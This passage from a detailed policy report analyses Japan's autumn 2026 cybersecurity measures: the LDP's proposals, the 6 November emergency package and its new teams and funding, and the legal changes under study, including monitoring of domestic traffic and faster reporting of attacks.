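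"The necessary arrangements" could have meant the party's headquarters, a committee of ministers or simply more staff. Takaichi agreed that her office should lead, but she did not accept the party's specific plan. Newtalk's headline, that Japan would set up an emergency command centre, therefore overstated what she had agreed to, and the article also attributes several of the party's demands to the government. EconoTimes correctly reported the same morning that the headquarters was still a proposal.

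Three days later Takaichi held the first of a new series of ministerial meetings on cybersecurity. The second, on 6 November, adopted the emergency package. She did not mention a Cyber Response Headquarters in her published remarks at either meeting. The meetings gave the party part of what it had wanted, since they brought the ministers together under the prime minister and gave the NCO the job of collecting information. She may have considered them a sufficient answer.

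## The cabinet's emergency measures, 21 October to 6 November

On 21 October, the day after the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters adopted its proposals, the developers of the programming language PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Over the next 16 days Takaichi held two meetings of ministers on cybersecurity, the cabinet released about ¥10 billion, and the ministers adopted an emergency package that included several new teams of specialists. The package consisted mostly of help and advice and put no new legal duties on companies. Companies received none of the ¥10 billion directly.

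### The PHP flaws

PHP runs on web servers and builds the pages visitors see. An estimated 70% of websites use it, and security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

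A software patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. The government had designed Project YATA-Shield in May for this kind of danger.

By 23 October the NCO and several ministries were urging organisations to install the fixes. The warning came quickly, but a shop owner who heard it might not have known whether it applied, because a hosting company or a contractor may have set up the shop's website with PHP years earlier. The shop has nothing to do if its hosting company updates PHP for all customers. But if it rents a whole server, someone has to log in and install the fix, and that person may be a contractor who no longer works for the shop.

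By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The lack of reported mass attacks is weak evidence of how many Japanese sites had installed the fix.

The flaws had a larger political effect. A senior official told the Asahi newspaper that they had convinced Takaichi's government it faced a major crisis. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) carried the remark in *日本投入100亿日元抗击黑客，高市早苗要求“调动政府的一切资源”* (2026). The article also connects the flaws with the LDP's warning that Japan was on the eve of an emergency, but the party's text is dated 20 October and so cannot have referred to them. The official's account may still explain why the government went from alerts to an emergency package within about two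 weeks, after three months of rising leaks.

### Takaichi's orders of 26 October

Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, announced the first ministerial meeting on the morning of 26 October, and it began at six that evening. He said that the leaks had already led to further harm and called the situation a serious threat to people's safety. 日本時事新聞 reported that he expected to attend with Takaichi and the seven ministers responsible for cybersecurity, the police, finance, communications, industry, transport and defence. His list did not include the agriculture minister, who oversees the restaurant trade, or the health minister, who oversees hospitals and hair salons. Restaurant chains and a system used by salons had suffered some of the largest leaks.

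Takaichi gave orders by name to only two ministers, in remarks that the prime minister's office published. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, received the most, probably because his ministry is responsible for small firms and for IPA. He was to:

- expand the Cybersecurity Otasuke-tai, the cheap "helper squad" service for small firms;
- greatly expand the advice desks for small firms, and send them information without waiting for them to ask;
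- bring forward a project in which "top gun" experts, with the help of advanced AI, attack systems in tests and then have the weaknesses repaired;
- bring forward a network of sensors to detect attacks along whole supply chains, including small suppliers.

Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for cybersecurity, was to persuade security companies to join the public-private council and work out how to extend Akazawa's two projects to other fields. He was also to coordinate work with allies on identifying attackers and lead early checks of government systems using advanced AI, with help from the AI Safety Institute.

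The other ministers received only the orders given to all ministers. Each was to check their own ministry's systems, look for funding, and quickly collect information from companies under attack in the industries the ministry supervises, not only infrastructure. The ministries would pass this information to the NCO, which would analyse it and publish separate advice for executives, specialists and the public. The NCO was also to work with the industry ministry to arrange for private experts to support victims from the first response to recovery.

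The order to collect information from every industry addressed the main weakness of early October, when the NCO had to ask companies in trouble for technical details. The order did not change the law. A ministry can ask a restaurant chain how the attackers got in, but the 2025 Act does not oblige the chain to answer. The request would also come while the chain's few technical staff were trying to get its website working again.

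Takaichi wanted victims to get the support they needed wherever they asked for it, starting with IPA and the police. This would take some work, because use of IPA's advice desk had grown much more slowly over the summer than reports of unauthorised access. 日本時事新聞 gives 309 consultations for July to September 2026, almost double the 162 of a year earlier. That was only seven more than the 302 in April to June, while reports to the PPC of unauthorised access rose from 514 to 750 between the two quarters. Many companies had evidently gone to hired specialists, to the police or to nobody. Some may not have known that the desk existed.

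Takaichi promised a package in the following week. She set no dates for the individual orders and no targets for how much the services should grow. Several of the projects already existed, since she asked Akazawa to bring them forward rather than begin them.

### The package of 6 November

The second meeting took place on Friday 6 November, within the week she had set. The cabinet had approved the money that morning. The Cabinet Secretariat scheduled half an hour for the meeting, from 5.15 to 5.45 p.m., with the package as the only item. Officials had therefore settled the contents in the 11 days since the first meeting.

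The package followed attacks on dozens of companies and government agencies, as the Associated Press reported in SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). Its measures fall under four headings, or pillars:

1. basic security measures, with the help of AI;
2. collecting information, investigation and analysis;
3. strategic action against attacks;
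4. help for victims and limits on further damage.

Takaichi also ordered longer-term work. Furukawa was to study amending the 2025 Act and to aim for much faster reports from core infrastructure operators, and the National Security Secretariat was to lead a study of rules on risky IT suppliers.

The engineer Jxck reviewed the package pillar by pillar on 19 November and approved of its starting point. He noted that AI appears in the first pillar's title as an addition to basic measures, and took the message to be that everyone should do the obvious things properly. He thought many of the known attacks had succeeded because of poor design or missing updates, which an attacker could have exploited without unusual AI. His assessment agrees with the NCO's alert of 5 November.

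### Basic measures, with the help of AI

The first pillar's best-known measure is the "top gun" team. The industry ministry is in charge of the team, which IPA was to set up by the end of November. In the passage that Jxck quotes, the ministry says the team will carry out penetration tests itself, using advanced AI that IPA provides. It will also train testers at the security companies that support private firms, give those companies somewhere to practise with AI, and develop and distribute testing tools.

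These tests address the autumn's attacks better than most of the government's earlier advice did, because a skilled tester can find mistakes specific to one website that a routine scan may miss. But one team could test only a small fraction of the companies that attackers reached in the autumn, and each company may have several websites. The training and tools matter more than the team's own tests because they could help hundreds of commercial testers work faster, though companies would still have to hire those testers.

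Distributing the tools carries some risk, since Artex also began as a testing tool. The ministry promised to make sure the team's members were trustworthy. It would need to be just as careful about who received the tools.

The government also brought forward AI checks of its own systems. Officials meant to finish scanning government and critical infrastructure systems by March 2027, according to a Nikkei newspaper report cited in a second report on 凤凰网. The communications ministry will be in charge of the checks for local governments and will form a support team with specialist companies to help them use AI models to look for flaws, according to the Sankei newspaper's report in ITmedia NEWS's *サイバー攻撃への緊急対策、「トップガン人材」チーム設立へ 予備費100億円支出* (2026). Neither report gives a deadline for the local governments, which run many small websites and often depend on contractors.

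By January 2027, the PPC aims to revise its guidelines on how companies must protect personal data. This measure has the widest reach but has attracted less attention than the others. The guidelines matter to almost every company that lost data in the autumn, including the restaurants, shops and rental firms that the 2025 Act does not cover. According to Jxck, the revision is part of a wider effort to have companies delete data they do not need. Deleting old records also protects former customers against attack methods nobody has thought of yet.

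A related measure would reduce the number of identity documents that companies collect. On 5 November the broadcaster FNN reported in *「サイバー救援隊」を政府が新設へ* (2026) that the government would promote wider use of My Number identity cards for safe identity checks. A company that checks the card's chip does not need to store a picture of a driving licence, which an attacker could steal. Jxck expects the package to speed up this change, and cites a television report that companies had already begun to give up personal data they held.

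### Information, investigation and analysis

Under the second pillar, the NCO will gather information from companies and ministries, while IPA and NICT work together on analysis and the police investigate. The organisations were already doing most of this. The main addition is that the government will approach security and cloud companies about joining the public-private council, whose early members were mostly core infrastructure operators.

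The October attacks show why security companies were invited. A company that monitors 200 clients can notice the same suspicious request at five of them on the same day, while each client sees only its own. GMO Internet Group's security unit found Artex, and Macnica described how the attackers explored websites. With more such companies on the council, the NCO could learn of a new method while the attacks were still going on.

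But security companies have reasons to hesitate. Members may have to hand over material when asked, and much of a security company's information belongs to its clients. These companies also sell their knowledge of attackers, which they would be sharing with competitors. The government can only invite them to join, and neither Jxck nor the Sankei report mentions a deadline for recruiting them.

The head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation of the large leaks of personal data the same day, 6 November, according to すまほん!!'s *AIにはAIで対抗を。日本政府が推奨、サイバー攻撃「緊急対策パッケージ」* (2026). The order came a little over two weeks after GMO published its findings. Japan's police are organised by prefecture, so companies attacked from one server may report to different forces. A joint investigation lets detectives combine those reports, which should help them find the servers.

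The police will also have a new unit, provisionally called the Fast Forensic Force, to preserve logs and other evidence soon after an attack. Some systems overwrite their logs after a few days, and a company in a hurry to reopen may erase other evidence when it reinstalls its software.

### Who comes to help

The third pillar includes most of the new teams, which news reports often treated as one. The package does not create a central team against hackers, although the Phoenix report on it opens by saying that Japan would spend ¥10 billion on one. The ¥10 billion is for other purposes.

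| Team | Who runs it | What it does, and for whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top gun" team | IPA, under the industry ministry | Tests systems before an attack; trains and equips security companies | End of November 2026 |
| Outreach team | NCO | Warns and advises organisations that seem likely to be attacked | End of November 2026 |
| Public-private cyber rescue squad | Government and private specialists | Helps companies and other organisations in the first stage after an attack, where need is high | End of March 2027 |
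| Joint response team | NCO, police and SDF | Goes to attacks that threaten national security or could seriously harm society or the economy | None reported |
| Cybersecurity Otasuke-tai (existing) | Private providers, under an industry ministry scheme | Monitors and supports small firms; the package adds help with recovery and backups | None reported for the additions |

The names of all the new teams except the "top gun" team were still provisional. The outreach team was the first with a confirmed start. Furukawa announced its launch on 27 November and, according to 日本時事新聞, expected it to have a few dozen people.

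The teams differ mainly in when they arrive and how serious the case must be. If the NCO learns that a group is attacking one model of VPN gateway, the outreach team can call companies that use it, whether they run a power grid or rent out cars. If an intruder then gets into the grid operator's network and threatens the power supply, the joint response team goes to help. After a similar break-in, the car-rental firm would more likely get the rescue squad, if officials judged its need great enough. A rental firm with one office and eight cars would probably depend on the helper squad, which helps only businesses that have already bought the service.

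The rescue squad comes closest to what companies lacked in October. A mid-sized firm with customer data worth stealing and no security staff is often too large for the helper squad and too ordinary for the joint response team. Yet the government gave itself almost five months to set up the rescue squad, the latest deadline for any of the new teams. The squad dominated the advance coverage on 5 November, including Jiji Press's *Japan's Emergency Package to Feature Cyber Rescue Squad* (2026), and readers could easily have concluded that help was about to arrive.

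It is also unclear how the teams will work together. Specialists who want to restore a service quickly may wipe the machines that the police want to examine, and the owner may have to choose between a quick recovery and the investigation. Jxck thought the government was trying to prevent such conflicts by defining each team's job, but he could not tell what skills the teams would have or how far their help would go. SDF members can now disable an attacker's server under strict conditions, but working inside a private company's network is a different activity and would presumably require the company's consent.

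The third pillar also covers active cyber defence. On 26 October Takaichi had said that the government would choose among all its options, including access and neutralisation, once it understood how an attack worked. The package also includes conferences and joint training to build closer personal ties with allied agencies, in the hope of more joint investigations. The government promised companies tools and manuals for threat hunting, which means searching their own networks for intruders. Jxck wondered what these would turn out to be. They will be most useful to companies whose staff can already read server logs.

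### Help for victims, and blocking websites

The fourth pillar is largely about telling victims where to get help. Businesses can contact the police, who have a desk for corporate victims, or get free advice from IPA and the Yorozu centres, which are public advice offices for small firms. Each ministry is to set up a desk for the industries it supervises. Individuals can start with their local consumer affairs centre, and the government's page lists more specific help for people whose data has leaked. The NCO put these contacts on its website on 30 October, before the package existed.

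Jxck considered the desks perhaps the most important part of the package, because many small services do not know what to do when an attack starts. He may be right for those companies, if the desks have enough staff. On 26 October Takaichi had asked for a single network of support, but the list still gives a company as many as four places to contact. A company that picks the wrong one relies on somebody to pass its case on.

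In the most controversial item, the government promised to study quickly how telecoms carriers could restrict access to prevent further damage, such as the misuse of leaked data. According to the Sankei report in ITmedia NEWS, officials have in mind "blocking", in which a carrier cuts off its customers' connections to a particular site. If attackers posted 6 million customers' details on a website, carriers could make the site unreachable for most people in Japan.

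To block a site, a carrier must check where its customers are trying to connect, including those who have nothing to do with the attack, so blocking may conflict with the secrecy of communications. It would also do little to stop criminals who want the data, since they can use a foreign connection or a copy of the site. It would mainly stop curious members of the public. Blocking might be more useful against fake websites that trick victims of a leak into entering their passwords, because ordinary users would not try to get around the block. The communications ministry will have to decide whether that is enough to justify blocking in its study of access restrictions, which Fujii announced four days later.

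### Where the first ¥10 billion goes

The money comes from the reserve fund, which the Diet approves each year for unexpected needs and the cabinet can spend without a new vote. 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026) gives the exact amounts, from the finance ministry's documents, the agencies' requests and a press conference by Katayama, the finance minister:

| Recipient | Amount | Use |
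|---|---|---|
| National Police Agency | ¥4,115,885,000 | Equipment and other resources for cybersecurity |
| Digital Agency | ¥3,799,517,000 | Security of the agency's systems |
| Cabinet Secretariat | ¥2,043,731,000 | AI checks of important systems at government bodies |
| Total | ¥9,959,133,000 | |

The amounts add up exactly, and they match the rounded figures Jxck takes from the finance ministry's record of the press conference. News On Japan's *Japan Approves 10 Billion Yen in Emergency Cybersecurity Funding* also reports that the money is for security equipment and inspections of government systems.

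Nikkei reported that about a fifth of the funding would pay for AI scans, which is consistent with the Cabinet Secretariat's share. But Nikkei said the scans would include critical infrastructure, while the budget heading refers to systems at "government bodies and others". The heading may also cover some infrastructure operators. Until the government publishes a list, it seems safer to assume that most of the money under this heading is for the state's own systems.

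The largest items in the police request are about ¥1.58 billion for software licences, ¥1.19 billion for equipment and ¥0.91 billion for computers. Another ¥0.2 billion is for training and related costs. Most of the money is for things the police can buy quickly. This is sensible for money meant to meet an immediate need, but licences and computers will help only if there are enough investigators to use them.

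Most of the Digital Agency's share is a response to unauthorised access, disclosed in September, to the Government Solution Service, an office IT platform that ministries share. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー対策に予備費約100億円 デジタル庁分の9割は不正アクセスを受けたGSS向け* (2026), the platform will receive ¥3.45 billion, more than a third of the emergency money. The repair may well have been urgent, since an intruder there could affect several ministries at once, but it does not help companies whose customers' data is for sale.

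Companies receive nothing directly, though some security firms will earn money from the licences and tests, and victims may benefit from better police work. The industry ministry, IPA, the communications ministry and the PPC are not listed as recipients. The "top gun" team, the additions to the helper squad, the AI checks for local governments and the new privacy guidelines would have to rely on existing budgets or future funding. The rescue squad would too, unless one of the three recipients pays for it from its share.

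Takaichi acknowledged that the ¥10 billion covered only immediate needs. She told Katayama and the other ministers to keep working on funding for the whole package, but gave no total. The fund still held about ¥699 billion afterwards, so a shortage of reserves did not limit the amount. It was probably limited because the three recipients had purchases ready to make, while the new teams did not yet have plans detailed enough to price. For comparison, the communications ministry was requesting nearly three times the ¥10 billion for quantum communications in the next fiscal year.

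### What became of the party's demands

The ministers adopted the package two weeks after Taira delivered the LDP's proposals to Takaichi, and the two documents have a good deal in common. The table shows which of the party's main demands the meetings took up, changed or passed over:

| The party's demand | The government's answer by 6 November | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More support for the helper squad | Help with recovery and backups added; funding unsettled | Adopted |
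| AI checks of the government's own systems | Brought forward, with ¥2.0 billion | Adopted |
| Direct contact with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Cooperation with overseas AI companies, without naming any | Adopted in general terms |
| A Cyber Response Headquarters led by the prime minister's office | Meetings of ministers under the prime minister | Altered |
| NCO direction of the first response to serious attacks | A joint team of the NCO, police and SDF | Altered |
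| "Top gun" experts for the state, with a new pay system | A testing team at IPA | Altered |
| Time limits, industry by industry, for keeping images of identity documents | A revision of the PPC's guidelines, planned for January | Altered |
| A study of compulsory My Number cards | Wider use of the cards for identity checks | Altered |
| Security information in annual securities reports | No mention in Takaichi's remarks or the accounts by Jxck and Sankei | Apparently left out |
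| Firmer use of the PPC's powers against companies that report late | No mention in the same places | Apparently left out |

The government most readily accepted demands for services and inspections. It seems to have passed over the two demands that would have put the most pressure on executives. It may have left out the one on the PPC because the PPC is an independent commission and ministers should not tell it whom to punish, though they could still have offered it more staff. The other concerned securities reports, which are the Financial Services Agency's responsibility, and the minister in charge of the agency was due at the first meeting.

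The change to the party's demand on identity images could be important. The party wanted definite retention periods, but a general guideline to delete what is no longer needed lets each company decide what it needs, and marketing departments tend to want to keep all their data. The PPC could still put definite periods into the January text.

The missing pay system is a larger practical problem. IPA, the NCO, the police, the SDF and the rescue squad will all be looking for the same scarce specialists who can analyse an intrusion. The rescue squad is supposed to solve this by borrowing them from private companies, but in a week when attackers have hit several hundred businesses, those specialists will already be busy with their own clients.

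## The changes to the law under study

At the 6 November meeting that adopted the emergency package, Takaichi also ordered studies of several changes to the law. The most important is an amendment to the 2025 Act that would let the government gather more information about attacks. A month later the government was still studying it and had announced no date for a bill.

Amending the Act requires a vote in the Diet, but ministries and regulators could make some of the other changes themselves by revising an order or a guideline. Two of these, faster reporting of attacks and stricter rules on keeping personal data, would have been useful in the autumn.

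### The order to amend the 2025 Act

Takaichi told Furukawa, the minister for cybersecurity, to study revising the Act so that the government could better detect attacks aimed at Japan. In her remarks, published by the prime minister's office, she did not say which articles she wanted to change. At a press conference on 10 November, a reporter asked Furukawa whether he would convene an expert panel and submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session. He gave no specific answer to either question, according to 日本時事新聞.

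The order came unusually early. The Act is due for review around 2030, and Takaichi wanted to strengthen the government's information-gathering a year before the provisions on communications information had to take effect.

The Diet passed the Act 11 months after the expert panel first met. If a new panel first met in January 2027 and an amendment took as long, the Diet would pass it around the end of that year. A narrow amendment could be quicker because the oversight commission already exists.

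### Why the Act stops at traffic with a foreign link

The hardest question is whether the government should be able to use data on communications that begin and end in Japan. The constitution protects the secrecy of communications, which under Japanese law covers what two people said, that they communicated at all, and when. A filter that keeps only internet addresses and times therefore still restricts that secrecy. The 2024 panel accepted only necessary and reasonable restrictions, so the government had to show why it needed each kind of traffic it wanted to collect.

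NLI Research Institute (2025) says the Act concentrates on attacks from abroad because police found that 99.4% of attack traffic came from foreign addresses.

The figure is weaker evidence than it seems. According to a note in the NCO's guide to the law, the police counted packets, the small units in which data travels, including those sent to unused internet addresses. Much of the traffic to these addresses comes from automatic scans. One scan can send millions of packets, while a thief who logs in to a website through a hijacked router in Japan sends very few. The figure is a good reason to watch foreign traffic, but it doesn't show that domestic traffic is unimportant.

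The Act also defines a foreign link by where the machines are, judged from their internet addresses, not by who is using them. If someone in Nagoya reads email on a server in California, that traffic has a foreign link. If an attacker abroad works through a computer in Tokyo, the last stage of the attack counts as domestic. The Act therefore already covers some private communications of people in Japan. Extending it to domestic traffic would add many more, such as a patient's messages to a local hospital.

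### The case for using domestic data

The LDP raised the idea at the very end of its 20 October proposals, as a fallback if data with a foreign link proved insufficient. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that the party's public notice about the proposals did not mention the idea.

The government and the ruling parties began discussing the change in earnest on 9 November, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026). Ruling-party members argued that the traffic covered by the current law does not provide enough information to prevent attacks. Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said only that the discussions would aim to strengthen information-gathering.

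Residential proxies, the hijacked home devices that attackers use to disguise their traffic, are the best argument for the change. Suppose an attacker abroad breaks into a car-rental company's website through a hijacked router in a house in Chiba. Once the communications provisions take effect, the government may be able to examine the connection from abroad to the router, but it will not be allowed to keep data on the connection from the router to the website. With data on both connections, analysts could compare times and traffic volumes, work out that the foreign machine was behind the break-in, and give the police a server to disable.

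Less intrusive methods can provide some of the same information. The rental company can give the police the router's address from its own logs, and the police can then ask the household or its internet provider for help. The communications ministry's study group has also proposed that internet providers warn the owners of hijacked devices. These methods are slower and depend on somebody noticing the attack and cooperating. Monitoring would help most when the victims had not noticed the attack.

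An amendment could take a lighter or a heavier form. Under the Act's voluntary agreements, a company may hand over all its traffic, but the government can keep only data on the part that came from abroad. The lighter amendment would let the government keep data on domestic traffic too, with the company's consent but not its customers'. The heavier one would let the government copy domestic traffic at a telecoms carrier without anyone's consent.

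Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Regierung will das Kommunikationsgeheimnis im Kampf gegen Cyberangriffe aufweichen* that on 2 December the government was again examining whether the authorities could use domestic traffic without the consent of those affected. It had apparently not ruled out this stronger measure.

### Objections, and how far the safeguards answer them

Lawyers had objected to the Act before the Diet passed it. In *能動的サイバー防御法案を考える* (海渡, 2025), a presentation to citizens and lawmakers in February 2025, the lawyer Yuichi Kaido called the bill a plan for constant surveillance of the internet. He questioned whether the oversight commission could protect privacy. He compared the bill point by point with an October 2024 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, and asked whether the government had seriously considered that decision. He also doubted that the police would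 follow the rules, citing the security police's wrongful investigation of the machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki.

The bill Kaido criticised covered only traffic with a foreign link. His objections would apply more strongly to domestic traffic, because more of it is communication between ordinary people.

The government's answer to the charge of "constant surveillance" is the Act's automatic filter, immediate deletion and advance approval by the commission. The charge is an exaggeration, since each compulsory collection has a time limit and applies to particular carrier facilities. But the government has to copy traffic before the filter can work on it, and most of that traffic will have nothing to do with an attack.

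The commission also has less control over voluntary agreements. 日本時事新聞 explains that the government has to notify the commission of an agreement but does not need its approval. Notification alone may be acceptable for foreign traffic to a power company, but there would be a good case for requiring approval if agreements also covered the domestic traffic of retailers or hospitals.

Furukawa was more cautious than his party. On 10 November he gave three reasons to think carefully about domestic data. Including traffic from abroad to Japan had already raised difficult issues. The government could gather more information by bringing more companies into the public-private council. And it did not yet know what practical problems the existing provisions would cause, because they might not start until November 2027.

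The last of these points is the strongest, because the LDP would turn to domestic data if foreign-linked data proved insufficient, and nobody can test that until the government has collected some foreign-linked data. 日本時事新聞 argues that this lack of experience does not justify leaving the next steps undecided, and wants the government to publish a timetable and draft rules on filtering, deletion and approval. The government could do that now, but it would be better to wait for some months of results before giving it the power to collect domestic data. A restriction on the secrecy of communications has to be necessary, and those results would be the best evidence of what foreign-linked data cannot show.

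Outside the Diet, Sugiyama (2026) argued in *Japan's Cyber-Intelligence Overhaul is an Opportunity to Champion the Rule of Law* that the reforms were a chance for Japan to show its commitment to the rule of law at home and abroad.

### Where the other parties stand

The parties' votes on a different bill are the best recent evidence of their views on the secrecy of communications. The bill amended the law on police duties to let the police connect remotely to phones and other devices and take information from them, which the police call "remote analysis". The same law contains the power to disable attack servers. The main targets of remote analysis are *tokuryu*, loosely organised criminal groups whose members often do not know one another.

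The legal scholar Konishi of Kwansei Gakuin University told a lower house committee on 5 November that the methods of analysis were unclear and that the bill did not specify the crimes it covered precisely enough, according to *通信の秘密保障「懸念」* in the Communist Party's newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (しんぶん赤旗, 2026). The committee approved the bill the next day, the same day Takaichi ordered the study of the 2025 Act. The upper house committee approved it on 1 December, and the Diet had passed it by 2 December, when Jiji Press published *Japan Enacts Law for Remote Analysis of "Tokuryu" Devices* (2026).

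| Committee | Voted for | Voted against |
|---|---|---|
| Lower house, 6 November | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, the Chudo group, Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito, Team Mirai and others | Communist Party |
| Upper house, 1 December | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Constitutional Democratic Party, Democratic Party for the People, Komeito, Sanseito | Communist Party, Inochi no To |

The votes come from *Shimbun Akahata*'s November and December reports. Communist lawmakers in both houses argued that the bill violated the secrecy of communications.

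These votes are an imperfect guide to the parties' views on domestic monitoring, because a party can accept a search of a suspected fraudster's phone and still oppose copying everyone's traffic at a carrier. But the large majorities show that most of the opposition supported new police powers despite objections based on secrecy.

At least one opposition party may want to go further than the government. On 27 October Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of the Democratic Party for the People, said his party would propose a new system or legal changes to counter AI attacks, which he called "Active Cyber Defense 2.0", according to 日本時事新聞. It is not clear from the name alone whether he wants to use domestic data.

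The LDP has a second proposal that affects the secrecy of communications. On 28 July its Intelligence Strategy Headquarters, a different party body from Taira's, called for a "foreign intelligence collection law" that would allow officials to intercept communications for national security. *Shimbun Akahata* objected that they could do so without a warrant and on arbitrary grounds. Under the 2025 Act the government may not keep the text of messages, whereas interception normally means listening to or reading them. If the government pursues both plans without keeping them clearly separate, people will reasonably suspect that data collected for cyber defence will end up in intelligence files.

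### Reports of attacks within hours

Takaichi wanted core infrastructure operators to report an attack to the government "within a few hours if possible", and on the same day at the latest. July's draft guidance interpreted the current rule as requiring a first report of most intrusions within three to five days and a full report within 30 days.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December an engineer at a regional grid company finds an unfamiliar account on the VPN gateway that leads to the control systems. By 11 a.m. the engineer's team has confirmed that an intruder created it. The deadlines would compare as follows:

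| Event | Present rule, with the draft guidance | Takaichi's target |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m.: engineer finds the account | The period for reporting has not started | She did not say whether it would start here |
| 11 a.m.: team confirms an intrusion | The period starts | The period would start here at the latest |
| First report reaches the government | Between Thursday and Saturday | By Monday afternoon if possible, and by midnight at the latest |
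| Full report | By 6 January | No change announced |

Under the target, the NCO could send a warning on Monday evening to other companies that use the same gateway. Under the present rule, it might not learn of the attack until Thursday or later, and by then an attacker with automated tools could have tried to break into every other grid company.

The grid company would probably not know much on Monday afternoon, and might not know how the intruder got in or whether they had reached the control systems. But Takaichi asked only for word that an attack had happened, and the present rule already limits the first report to what the operator knows. 日本時事新聞 therefore argues that a deadline of a fixed number of hours would not force a company to complete its investigation by then. It wants the government to write the number into the rules because companies can interpret "promptly" differently.

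The ministries could require faster reporting without a vote in the Diet, because the Act creates the duty to report but a joint ministerial order sets the timing. Takaichi did not say whether she wanted a new order or faster reporting under the present one.

A legal deadline of "the same day" would also give companies unequal time to report. A company would have 15 hours if it found an intruder at 9 a.m. but only one hour if it found the intruder at 11 p.m. A fixed limit, such as six hours from confirmation, would give every company the same time. The faster deadline would achieve little unless the NCO had people on duty overnight to read the reports.

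Penalties would do little to enforce the reporting deadline, because a company that reports four days late pays nothing if it does so before a minister orders it to. KDDI Research notes that the prime minister can urge the minister to give such an order.

The target would not help when the operator itself is told late, as in Watanabe's example of a cloud provider that takes three days to tell its client. Operators could use their contracts to require providers to warn them within hours too.

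Nor does the target apply to most of the companies that lost customer data in the autumn, which report to the PPC instead.

### Suspicious traffic to private companies

Takaichi asked Furukawa to study how the NCO, which already monitors ministries' systems, could also detect and analyse suspicious traffic to private companies. The study was to draw on examples from other major countries, which she did not name. According to KDDI Research, the 2024 panel had looked mainly at the United States, Britain and Australia when it discussed how governments share information with companies.

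This order is separate from the LDP's request about domestic data, though the two could overlap. The NCO could place sensors at the edge of a company's network with the company's agreement and look only at traffic from abroad. That would be close to what article 12 of the Act will already allow. The government would need a new law to make monitoring compulsory or to keep data on traffic from within Japan. Takaichi did not say which of these options she had in mind.

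Monitoring of this kind could have shown some of what happened in the autumn. The attack machines that GMO Internet Group first examined had targeted about 20 companies. Each company would see only the traffic to its own systems, but an office monitoring all of them could notice the same address connecting to one after another and warn the rest.

It would be much worse at finding how the attackers got in. Most websites encrypt their traffic, so a sensor outside the server can detect that somebody connected but not which page they asked for. That evidence is in the company's own logs, which the NCO would still need the company to read and share.

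It would also have to choose which companies to watch. Starting with firms that hold data for many others, such as shop platforms and cloud email services, would protect the most people per sensor.

### Risky suppliers

Takaichi gave her order on supply chains to the National Security Secretariat, which staffs the National Security Council. She asked it to lead a study of rules to reduce the risk from IT systems and equipment in the public and private sectors, while ministries checked the government's own systems.

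The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 already requires core infrastructure operators to notify ministers about designated equipment. Under the 2025 Act, a supplier with a flawed product need only try to comply with a minister's requests. The new rules could require suppliers to comply, or extend equipment checks to companies outside core infrastructure.

Takaichi's choice of the secretariat over the industry ministry suggested that she was thinking about suppliers under foreign influence as well as careless ones, though she named no country or company in her remarks. The two problems need different rules, because barring untrustworthy makers from sensitive networks does not make honest ones release patches faster. In the autumn, Japanese companies suffered more visibly from poorly secured contractors and service providers than from equipment with hidden code or components.

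### Personal data and identity cards

Of the changes under study, the PPC's revision of its guidelines has the clearest date. The PPC aims to finish it in January 2027, Jxck reports. The privacy law already requires companies to protect personal data properly and to try to delete what they no longer need. The guidelines explain what this means in practice, and the PPC can refer to them when deciding whether a company has broken the law.

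Firm guidance from the PPC could change companies' behaviour without an amendment to the privacy law. If the PPC wrote that a rental company should delete a licence scan after checking the customer's identity, a company that kept six million scans would have trouble defending itself. The LDP had asked for retention periods for each industry. Neither Takaichi's orders nor Jxck's account of the package includes a change to the law, so companies would still only have to "try" to delete data, and the penalties would stay the same.

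Making My Number identity cards compulsory, as the party asked the government to consider, would need a new law, because residents now choose whether to apply for one. A company that accepts only the card's chip as proof of identity may lose customers who have no card. If everyone had a card, companies could require the chip without that risk.

The LDP wanted the government to add more services to the card, put it on smartphones and help people who struggle with digital technology. The package promotes the card without making it compulsory. Promoting it first seems better, since the government could require businesses to stop storing images before making the card compulsory. Driving licences also have chips, and banks were already switching to reading chips in October. 日本時事新聞, which supports most of the party's programme, pointed out that making the card compulsory would directly affect citizens'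 rights and that the government would have to explain exactly what it planned.

### Security in companies' annual reports

Listed companies already describe their main business risks in their annual securities reports, and many mention cyberattacks in general terms. The LDP asked the Financial Services Agency and other bodies to have companies include important information about their defences. The government could require this by changing a Cabinet Office order on disclosure, without a new law.

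A company could usefully tell investors how often its board discusses security, whether outside testers examine its websites and how long it should take to recover from an attack. It should not list its unpatched systems, because that would help attackers. The requirement would not cover unlisted companies, including many small service providers that hold other firms' data. Takaichi did not mention the proposal on 6 November, and it remained a request from the party.

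### Telecoms and AI rules

The communications ministry's study group on data protection at carriers expects to finish in summer 2027, and any new rules would come later. If the group recommends changing a law, the Diet might not vote until autumn 2027 or the ordinary session of 2028. Fujii, the communications minister, explained the need for the study by calling carriers "infrastructure within infrastructure".

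The ministry is separately studying how carriers could restrict access to stop attacks, which raises the same constitutional problem as domestic monitoring. A common answer on what carriers may examine, and for whom, would help both studies.

The government is also reviewing its AI law. Takaichi told a French-hosted meeting on AI security on the evening of 9 November that Japan would review the law and related systems. Furukawa said the next day that a working group under the government's AI strategy panel had started the review at the end of October. A revised law might require developers in Japan to test their models for misuse, but it would have little effect on attackers who download a foreign tool such as Artex.

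### The stage of each proposal

The table gives the position in early December 2026:

| Proposal | What it would require | Stage |
|---|---|---|
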